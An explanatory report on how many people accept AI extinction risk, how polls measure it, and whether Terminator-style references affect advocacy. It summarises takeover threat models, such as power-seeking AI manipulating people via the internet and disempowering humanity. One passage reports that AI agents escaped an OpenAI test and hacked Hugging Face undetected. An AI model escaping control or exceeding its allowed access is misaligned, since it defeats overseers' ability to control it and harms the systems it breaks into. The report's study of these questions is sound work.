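# Public acceptance of AI extinction risk, and whether science-fiction references help or hurt advocacy

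## The extinction claim, its resemblance to science fiction, and how opinion is measured

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Some leading computer scientists, heads of AI companies and campaigning organisations consider it a serious prospect, while other researchers consider it speculation. One difficulty for people who want the public to act on the warning is that much of their audience already knows the story from films. Researchers can test whether that familiarity helps or hurts, and measure how many people already believe the warning.

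### The claim in two steps

The argument is that AI systems may become more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking, including the design of better AI systems, and may then pursue goals that people do not share.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, illustrates both with animals in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Humans control tigers because humans are smarter, so if humans give up their place as the smartest species, they may also give up control. To illustrate the problem of goals, the institute describes someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without any ill will toward ants. It adds that such a system would not need a robot body, because with an internet connection it could make money and then pay or manipulate people to do the physical work.

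A person can accept one step and reject the other, for instance by expecting machines far cleverer than humans that still do what their makers intended. The blog Cold Takes argues for the steps separately. One essay argues that AI systems could defeat all of humanity if something directed them to. A later one, *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, argues that today's methods of development would probably lead sufficiently powerful systems to aim for this unless people took specific countermeasures. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, divides the argument into more steps. It claims that people will probably build systems with long-term goals, that such systems may seek power, that they could succeed in disempowering humanity, and that people might build them despite knowing the risks. The argument ends in an "existential catastrophe",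 a wider term than extinction because it also covers futures in which humans survive but permanently and severely lose control.

Estimates of the danger vary enormously. The research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, gives one of the highest, putting the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments soon respond with aggressive policy. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that most goals a superhuman system could have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it might bring about would not support human life.

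Critics reject the reasoning as well as the number. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold, often unsupported claims and little attention to the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such future would require. An older objection disputes the first step of the argument, an explosion in AI ability. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who later signed the best-known warning about extinction, told Popular Science in 2015 that researchers with decades in the field know how quickly problems outgrow the available computing power, so more resources need not produce such an explosion.

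### The statement of May 2023

That warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the San Francisco nonprofit released on 30 May 2023. Its one sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree to it.

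According to the preamble, experts found it hard to speak openly about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted those who took them seriously to see how many others did too. A release note on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming eccentric.

The signatories made that plausible. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had repeated the phrase about extinction to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues recount.

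The sentence includes no probability of extinction or explanation of how it would happen. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can sincerely sign it if they think a small chance of everyone dying deserves attention. This makes it easy to agree with, and pollsters have since asked the public about it.

### Films and press pictures

Films have shown both steps for decades. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills members of its crew. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI called Skynet turns on humanity. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) traces the red eyes of the film's cyborg to HAL's. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have already defeated humanity and keep people alive inside a simulated world, which is closer to permanent loss of control than to extinction.

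Of these, *The Terminator* has most influenced how people talk about AI. According to Reason's *The Terminator* (2024), artificial intelligence "has long been synonymous with Skynet" for people who know their popular culture. Watts (2024), in the newspaper article *The Terminator at 40*, credits the film and its sequels with an outsized influence on how people frame the threat.

The extinction claim only partly resembles science fiction. The Future of Life Institute complains that newspapers typically present the worry as one about consciousness, evil and robots, and that the argument depends on none of them. A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. But academics have added to the confusion, along with journalists and film-makers. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the academic papers they reviewed also tie loss of control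 to consciousness or sentience, and one paper predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Advocates who say the real concern is nothing like the films are describing one version of it, and some scholars hold another.

Complaints about press coverage go back at least to January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published a mild open letter on research priorities. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and the BBC for headlines about the letter that conjured up "skeletal androids stomping human skulls". The institute has also complained about the pictures that accompany AI stories, typically of an evil-looking robot with a weapon. In a University of Delaware thesis, Obozintsev concluded from news coverage and readers' comments that killer robots in entertainment give audiences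 a foundation for understanding AI.

The pictures may be less common than the complaints suggest. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025), in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, coded 818 images that accompanied articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines. Robots made up 16 percent of the objects pictured in 2019 and 7 percent in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People made up 44 and 45 percent, and were usually the subjects of the articles. The robots shown in the later period were almost always humanoid.

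Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite an earlier automated analysis, though they had trouble judging the quality of its data. It found that robots were the most common type of image and were on the rise between 2015 and 2019. Their own sample covers every article about AI in quality titles from one country, so it cannot show which images editors choose for stories about extinction.

Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, reviewed the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He found that most reporting on AI takes its lead from industry and is generally positive, though he acknowledged that some articles carry a still from a *Terminator* film. Much of the research he reviewed predates the boom in generative AI.

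### The news of summer 2026

The extinction claim returned to the headlines between July and September 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, a rival developer, publicly quit, fearing that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity, and the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10 percent within a decade. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, published in The Straits Times as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies asking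 for a slowdown. The amount of news between 2023 and late 2026 matters when comparing opinion polls from those two periods.

### How a poll works

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults whether they worry that AI could wipe out humanity. To describe the whole country, she needs a representative sample, one whose mix of ages, incomes, political loyalties and so on matches the population's, but she will rarely get one. Say half the country's adults are under 45, but 700 of her respondents are, because younger people answer online surveys more readily. If 50 percent of the younger respondents and 30 percent of the older ones worry, a plain count gives 44 percent. She can correct the imbalance by weighting, which means counting each older respondent as 1.67 people and each younger one as 0.71, so that each age group contributes half of the total. The weighted figure is 40 percent.

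Chance still affects the result, since another 1,000 people would have answered a little differently. The margin of error measures this variation. For a sample of this size, it is about 3 points either way, giving a range of 37 to 43 percent. Pollsters conventionally choose the range so that, if they repeated the poll many times, 95 in every 100 ranges would contain the true figure.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll, with 1,277 respondents, also had a margin of error of 3 points. A change between two polls is less certain than either poll's result, because both samples have sampling error. The Straits Times noted that the share of Americans who see AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on that change is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be noise.

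A margin of error accounts only for random sampling error. If the people who join survey panels are unusually interested in technology, weighting by age will not correct for that. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, faced this problem when it surveyed Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement in June 2023. It recruited 2,503 people from an online panel and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered the questions and passed attention checks. It modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and applied the pattern to the known make-up of the adult population.

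As a check, they weighted the sample a second way, accounting for how often people use the internet, and the results barely changed. Neither method covered the roughly 7 percent of American adults who never go online. The researchers also expected answers about the likelihood of extinction to depend heavily on the question's wording and the response options, a source of error that weighting can't remove.

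### How a survey experiment works

The pollster now wants to know whether mentioning *The Terminator* would have changed her 40 percent figure. She could compare respondents who have seen the film with those who have not, but the two groups probably differ in age and in how much they like technology, and either difference might explain why one group is more worried.

So she runs a survey experiment with another 1,000 people. Her software randomly assigns half of them to read a short paragraph explaining the extinction claim, and the other half to read the same paragraph with an extra sentence comparing the scenario to *The Terminator*. Everyone then answers the same question about worry. Random assignment makes the two halves alike, on average, in everything except the extra sentence, including traits nobody thought to measure.

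The people who read the plain paragraph are the control group, the baseline for the comparison. If the control group had read nothing, the experiment would have measured the combined effect of the film reference and the explanation, and the pollster could not have said which part caused the effect.

Random assignment and representative sampling solve different problems. An experiment that randomly assigns question wording can give a sound estimate of a sentence's effect on its participants even if the panel is unbalanced, though the effect may differ among people who would never join a panel. A poll that uses only one version of the question can't measure the effect of any sentence in it, even if the sample is perfectly representative.

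Suppose 40 percent of the control group worry, against 37 percent of those who read about the film. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 9-point drop to a 3-point rise. The pollster can report that she didn't detect an effect, but not that there is none, because her experiment was too small to rule out a drop that any campaigner would care about. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin would shrink to between 1 and 2 points, and a difference close to zero would be evidence that the sentence about the film hardly matters.

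The opposite mistake is to test so many questions that one shows an effect by chance. If the pollster asked twenty unrelated questions and the film sentence affected none of them, there would still be about a 64 percent chance that at least one would show a "significant" difference by the usual standard. To guard against this, she can preregister the study by filing a dated plan, before collecting any data, that names the main question, the number of people she will recruit and the analysis she will run. Readers can then tell the test she planned from a pattern she noticed afterwards.

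Advocates deciding how to talk about extinction risk need to know how many people already accept it and how science-fiction references affect the people who hear them. Polls can estimate acceptance, but the result depends on what each pollster means by "accept". Only an experiment that varies the reference and keeps the rest of the message the same can directly measure the reference's effect.

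## Concern, likelihood, priority and salience: four ways to measure acceptance

Polls reporting that people accept that AI poses an extinction risk have usually measured one of four things. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about the risk. Perceived likelihood is the chance they give extinction, as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat likely". Priority is agreement that reducing the risk should rank with other major public goals. Salience is how high the issue ranks when people say which problems matter most.

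A person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction this century at 2 percent. She may well agree that governments should work on preventing it, yet go for weeks without thinking about it and name housing when asked for the country's biggest problem. Whether a pollster counts her as accepting the risk depends on which question they ask.

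### American opinion in the spring of 2023

Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in a national survey of 2,444 American adults in April 2023, which used the same methods as its June survey on the Center for AI Safety's statement. The figures are too old to describe current opinion, but they are still useful because the researchers used several of the measures with the same people.

In June, an estimated 59 percent of adults agreed with the statement, 26 percent disagreed, and 12 percent were neutral. On a separate question, 58 percent said they supported the statement and 22 percent opposed it. Rethink Priorities cautioned that agreeing with the statement might not mean supporting any particular policy, and that people might back a policy without thinking AI belongs in the same category as nuclear war. In April, 70 percent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug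 Administration regulates medicines.

In the same June survey, an estimated 68 percent of adults said they worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Since 59 percent agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority, at least 27 percent (59 + 68 − 100) must have agreed while worrying little or not at all.

In April, 72 percent of respondents had worried little or not at all, so the publicity around the statement had made little difference. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent about 52 percent of the time, and 50 percent would mean no change.

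Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry because it thought the usual word, "concerned", was ambiguous. People who say they are concerned that AI might end the human race may mean that they think it probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. Asking about daily life gets closer to anxiety. But the question covered every negative effect of AI, including lost jobs, and the people who worried most were mainly those who expected AI to do more harm than good in general. People who worried about extinction presumably counted it as a negative effect too, so the 28 percent who worried at least a fair amount in April are probably an upper limit on daily worry about extinction. The researchers had no comparable figure for other subjects, and perhaps few people worry daily about nuclear war either.

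The April respondents rated likelihood on a verbal scale. Only 9 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent thought so for the next 50 years. Yet 67 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, which is the first step of the extinction argument.

Some respondents may have hidden a belief that would make them look unhinged, or professed one to avoid looking naive. To check, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 percent and the average was 18 percent, while 9 percent of respondents said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that a few respondents hid their belief, but it could equally mean that people overestimate how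 many others hold an unusual view. Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

### The same question with a different answer format

In June, Rethink Priorities dropped the verbal scale and asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with April's 9 percent, because it is an average of probabilities and the April figure was a share of people.

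The average was also a poor guide to the typical answer. The median was 15 percent, the most common answer was about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of adults would have said exactly zero. Five people who answered 1, 1, 15, 40 and 73 percent would produce the same pattern. Their average is 26 percent, though none of them gave an answer near it and two of them think extinction very unlikely. A campaigner who says that Americans put the chance at one in four is reporting the average correctly but gives a false impression of what a typical American thinks.

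According to the June report, 66 percent of adults had chosen "not at all likely" in April, although the report doesn't specify the time span. The new format explains part of the gap between that and the 13 percent at zero. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent has to type a 1 when asked for a number, but can reasonably tick "not at all likely" when the next option is "slightly likely". The format doesn't as easily explain why half of the population answered 15 percent or more, because few people would call a one-in-seven chance of human extinction "not at all likely".

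The deadline also moved to 2100, 77 years away, and the June questionnaire contained a statement that prominent people in the field had signed. Respondents weren't randomly assigned to a format, so we can't tell from these surveys how much of the difference came from the format. Rethink Priorities also doubted that everyone who gave a percentage understood what it implied. The level in any one survey therefore deserves little trust. A change between two surveys that used the same format would be more informative.

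### AI beside other ways for humanity to end

The percentage of people who fear extinction from AI is hard to interpret without knowing how many fear extinction from other causes. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens how concerned they were about nine possible causes. AI ranked fifth, with 46 percent very or somewhat concerned. Nuclear weapons and world war ranked highest at 66 percent each, followed by a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52). Fewer people were concerned about an act of God (42), an asteroid impact (37), a worldwide inability to have children (31) or an alien invasion (25) than about AI.

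The order changed when YouGov asked how likely each cause was. AI dropped to seventh, with 44 percent calling it at least somewhat likely, and an act of God rose to third with 62 percent. So at least a fifth of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end the human race but were not especially concerned about it.

YouGov's 44 percent is much higher than the 9 and 22 percent that Rethink Priorities reported from the same month. YouGov set no deadline, so a respondent who thought AI might cause human extinction centuries from now could answer "somewhat likely". The verbal scales also differed, and respondents may choose "somewhat" more readily than "moderately".

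Rethink Priorities got a far lower figure by asking for the single most likely cause of extinction. Only 4 percent picked AI, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. Because the question recorded only first choices, AI could be second on many people's lists and still come last, as one of the researchers pointed out in the discussion under the report.

The measures can give opposite results by age. In the YouGov poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30 percent of those 65 and older. Younger people in Rethink Priorities' April survey were also more likely to see some chance of extinction from AI. But in June the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, disagreed most with making the risk a global priority, although a majority of them still supported the statement. An advocate seeking a sympathetic audience would therefore choose young people based on the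 first two measures but not the third. YouGov and Rethink Priorities used different panels, so part of the contrast may come from who answered.

YouGov's concern figure was repeated most widely. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* took the 46 percent "at face value" and suggested that people who discuss the risk might not need to worry so much about sounding like science fiction. The poll can't support that suggestion, because YouGov did not ask what respondents thought of people who warn about the risk. A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion, so a threat can sound like science fiction and still concern many people. Ten percent were concerned about all nine causes on the list, and they make up roughly a fifth of the 46 percent who were concerned about AI.

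### Where AI ranks among public problems

Salience tends to produce the lowest figures, and it may matter most to politicians. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions largely decide what happens to it. For AI, they rely on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, carried out by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. A commenter on *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a forum post about the results, noted that AI came last on the list.

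When the Seismic Foundation asked about AI directly, 60 percent of respondents were concerned about it replacing human relationships and 57 percent about mass unemployment, according to the press release for the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60 percent across several polls, including this one. The foundation's chief executive, Sander Volten, concluded that AI "already is a matter of public concern", while Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, wrote that AI has low salience. Both can be right, because Volten was describing whether people are concerned about AI, while Trippenbach and colleagues were describing how it ranks against other issues.

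The low rank also needs careful interpretation. Trippenbach and colleagues call the respondents "unprompted", but the survey probably gave them a list of issues to rate. A Swedish follow-up, Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse", 2026), used such a list. Futurion, a think tank, and Seismic asked 2,013 Swedes how big a problem each issue on it is today. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2050 could honestly answer that it isn't a very big problem today.

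When a survey lists issues separately, worry about AI can also be counted under other issues. The Swedes expected AI to worsen unemployment and disinformation most of all, and a respondent who calls unemployment a very big problem may have AI partly in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the five countries, where they think people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures on their lives. These results don't measure the salience of extinction specifically, because the item on the list was AI in general.

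Salience can also rise quickly. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported that by 2026, just over a third of respondents in a 15-country poll ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Unlike Seismic's question, this one asked about the future.

### Whether naming extinction suggests the answer

Nearly all of these figures come from people who were not talking about extinction until a pollster brought it up. The sharpest argument over whether that distorts the answers is about a survey of experts. AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Half said 5 percent or more, and the result made headlines in January 2024.

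Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them reflected the perspective of people already convinced of the danger. Some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, objecting that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

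Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. A researcher who never raises the subject may reject the idea, or may accept it but have other things on her mind, and the only way to tell which is to ask her directly.

The objection still has some force, and YouGov found evidence for it among the public. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. But 66 percent of the same sample then said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the human race ending, so at least 23 percent gave inconsistent answers. Naming a cause evidently makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

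The material before the question seems to matter less. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race, just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics on social media complained. For the nine-threat poll, YouGov moved that material to the end, added the other eight causes and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible, as 10 percent did. The total was 46 percent both times. Because YouGov changed several things at once, some effects could have cancelled out, but the earlier questions do not seem to have inflated the figure.

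YouGov also randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings of a question about pausing AI development, with and without the arguments on each side. Support ranged only from 57 to 61 percent, but with about 330 people per wording, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 7 points.

Both YouGov polls named AI as the cause, so comparing them can't show how much naming it raised concern. The figure for alien invasion, which YouGov named in the same list, gives a rough idea: 25 percent were concerned. If naming a threat were enough to produce AI's 46 percent, concern about aliens should have been about as high. Some people sincerely fear aliens, so naming alone probably accounts for less than 25 points of AI's figure.

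### Letting people name the danger themselves

An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words, without the pollster suggesting an answer. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), received 4,260 responses. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent). Only 3 percent named existential risk. O’Donovan and colleagues also criticised the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which in their view obscures how uncertain and varied the field is.

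O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. The figure shows that few researchers put the subject first, but not that the other 97 percent dismiss it, because each could name only one worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might well be more worried about misuse, which is already happening. The 3 percent also excludes a further 4 percent of answers that were coded separately as concerns about keeping AI aligned with human values and under control, although the extinction argument depends on a failure to do so.

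Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 British adults in July and August 2024, giving them three blank spaces to name the things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". A year earlier, YouGov had shown Britons a list of possible causes and let them pick up to three.

| Cause of extinction | Picked from a list, 2023 | Named without a list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
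| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

Almost everyone in the open-ended survey filled in all three blanks, whereas people choosing from the list picked about two causes on average. The extra answers should have raised every figure in the right-hand column, which makes the fall for AI more striking. The figure for nuclear weapons also fell, but Rethink Priorities counted general answers such as "war" separately, and 75 percent named war or weapons of mass destruction of some kind. There was no similar category that could have taken many answers from AI. The Existential Risk Observatory had earlier asked Americans and the Dutch a similar open question, and 7 and 11 percent named AI.

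Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for the gap between 9 and 17 percent. People may not think of extinction from AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out because they think it would look silly, until a pollster signals that it is an acceptable answer by listing it. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Advocates would gain by mentioning the subject more often if the first is, and by making it more respectable if the second is, as the organisers of the 2023 statement were trying to do.

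Open questions record what came to mind, but not how seriously the person takes it. Someone who wrote "AI" in the third blank may think the chance of AI causing extinction is one in a thousand. This question was also not fully open, because it had already raised the subject of extinction and asked people only for the cause.

### Reading a headline figure

Comparing two figures for acceptance requires knowing which of the four measures each pollster used, the exact wording, the time span and the alternatives that respondents could choose or rate. In October 2026, for example, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 33 percent of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is closest to a measure of perceived likelihood, though some people may call a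 risk high because the outcome is terrible. The question as reported had no deadline, and the other risks were harms from AI such as hacking and job losses, not other causes of extinction. It would be unsound to compare the 33 percent with YouGov's 44 percent from 2023 and conclude that belief had fallen, or with Rethink Priorities' 9 percent and conclude that it had more than tripled.

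## How many people accept the risk, from 2019 to late 2026

On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Four months earlier, only 27 percent of registered voters polled by The Argument, an American magazine, thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

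Politico's September poll came out between the two. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate risk. The poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times, both also from September, asked about harm in general. The table paraphrases the questions. Quinnipiac's fieldwork dates and sample size come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

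| Poll | Fieldwork (2026) and sample | Subject of the question | Answers | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% | Concern |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | AI companies not going far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried | Concern, but not about extinction |
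| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried | Concern, but not about extinction |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% | Perceived likelihood |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Perceived likelihood |
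| YouGov | February–March, 2,177 adults | "A technology" ending the human race | Very concerned 14%, somewhat 26%, not very 26%, not at all 19% | Concern, but not about AI specifically |

Most of the gap between 27 and 73 percent probably comes from how the questions were worded, rather than from people changing their minds over the summer. Quinnipiac asked about concern over something that "could potentially" happen, while The Argument asked whether extinction was likely.

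Polls can have very different results even when they all ask about likelihood. In 2025, 53 percent of Americans told Yahoo and YouGov it was somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity", according to Android Central. That is almost double The Argument's figure from the following year, and it seems very unlikely that belief in extinction halved in between. "Somewhat likely" is an easy answer to choose. In the same poll, 60 percent thought AI would probably help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13 percent gave both answers.

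On Politico's scale, a "moderate risk" might mean 2 percent to one respondent and 30 percent to another, and the question gave no time frame. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction, close to the 37 percent who chose one of Politico's top two answers. But the wordings differ too much to treat the 4-point gap as a decline.

### What worries the 73 percent

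Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose agents. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 40 percent of Americans were concerned about it but did not choose agents as the greater worry. CBS News found the same order when it asked about the two dangers separately.

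The usual extinction argument is about AI systems that pursue their own goals, but many people who say they worry about human survival may instead be imagining a terrorist or a hostile government using AI as a powerful tool. They may still be worried about extinction, since misuse could in principle kill everyone too. Most of CBS's respondents worried about both misuse and AI acting on its own, so choosing misuse as the greater worry doesn't mean dismissing the other.

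Concern about survival also doesn't always come with a gloomy view of AI in general. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, so at least 20 percent were concerned about survival but did not expect this.

Support for stopping development depends on which other options a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue. Some of the 48 percent would presumably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one. Ordinary regulation has much more support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

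Very few people treat extinction as an election issue. In The Argument's poll, 6 percent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Another figure from the poll is that 25 percent thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, so nearly everyone who thought it likely considered at least two other issues more important. Jain, who directs political data for the magazine, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger remains theoretical for people who don't see AI affecting their own lives. They thought opinion could shift quickly if those people began to see it.

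The AI fears in Chapman University's annual survey in California are also closer to daily politics than to extinction. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI entered the top ten for the first time in spring 2026 data. The fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third, and the fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year.

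An AP-NORC poll reported in October found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Bulgarian article *Според повечето американци изкуственият интелект се развива твърде бързо* ("Most Americans think AI is developing too fast"). The article quotes a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the robots that kill humanity in *The Terminator*, but said his biggest concern was losing jobs, including his own.

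### YouGov's repeated question

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November 2023, 43 percent of a new sample of 1,989 adults were (YouGov, 2023).

The figure then fell to 36 percent in a survey of 1,110 adults around the start of December 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). It was 37 percent in March 2025 and back at 43 percent by the end of June (YouGov, 2025).

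The fall between late 2023 and late 2024 is larger than chance would usually produce with samples of this size. The 2025 recovery is less certain. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June survey. If the March sample was about as large, the margin on the change is nearly 6 points, almost exactly the size of the rise. The share who were very concerned was 19 percent in April 2023 and 16 percent in June 2025, so there was no sign by then that this group was growing.

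YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026. Concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent.

These figures probably mean that total concern is higher now than in June 2025, when it was 43 percent. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults and conservatives about a third, concern among everyone else would have to be about 31 percent or less for the national figure not to exceed 43 percent. That is possible, but it would be strange for moderates to be so much less worried than both liberals and conservatives.

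YouGov's total of 41 percent doesn't belong in this series, although it is consistent with the other figures, because the question asked about "a technology" ending the human race and didn't name AI. Some of those respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, and others might have been more worried if the question had named AI.

Older polls by other companies, combined with Quinnipiac's 73 percent, can also look like a steady climb over seven years. In 2019, 57 percent of American voters told a ScottRasmussen.com survey that AI was at least somewhat of a threat to the human race, as Hot Air's *Poll* reported. In May 2023, 61 percent of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could put humanity's future at risk.

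But these were three different questions. The 2019 survey covered only voters and asked how serious a threat AI was. Only 16 percent called it very serious, and a person could call it "somewhat" of a threat without worrying about it. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether people believed there was a risk, and Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were. Polls taken within a few months of each other in 2026 differ by much more than the 16 points between 57 and 73 percent, so differences in wording could easily explain the whole apparent rise.

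### The gap between liberals and conservatives

The 17-point gap that YouGov found between liberals and conservatives seems to conflict with Politico's poll, in which 17 percent of both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's 2024 voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, wrote of Politico's results in *Poll* (2026) that both sides of politics "have the same fear".

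The two groups differ further down the scale. The Blaze reports that 26 percent of Harris voters saw a significant risk and 29 percent a moderate one, compared with 17 and 27 percent of Trump voters. The Express Tribune reports that 70 percent of Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Politico therefore found a gap of about 10 points, which disappears only for the most extreme answer.

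The rest of the difference between 10 and 17 points probably comes mainly from how the pollsters grouped people. Many Harris voters and some Trump voters call themselves moderates. Grouping by vote mixes them in with the liberals and conservatives, which should narrow the gap between the two groups. YouGov also broke down the answers to its question about "a technology" by party, which allows a rough test. Forty-six percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned, a gap of 9 points, similar to Politico's.

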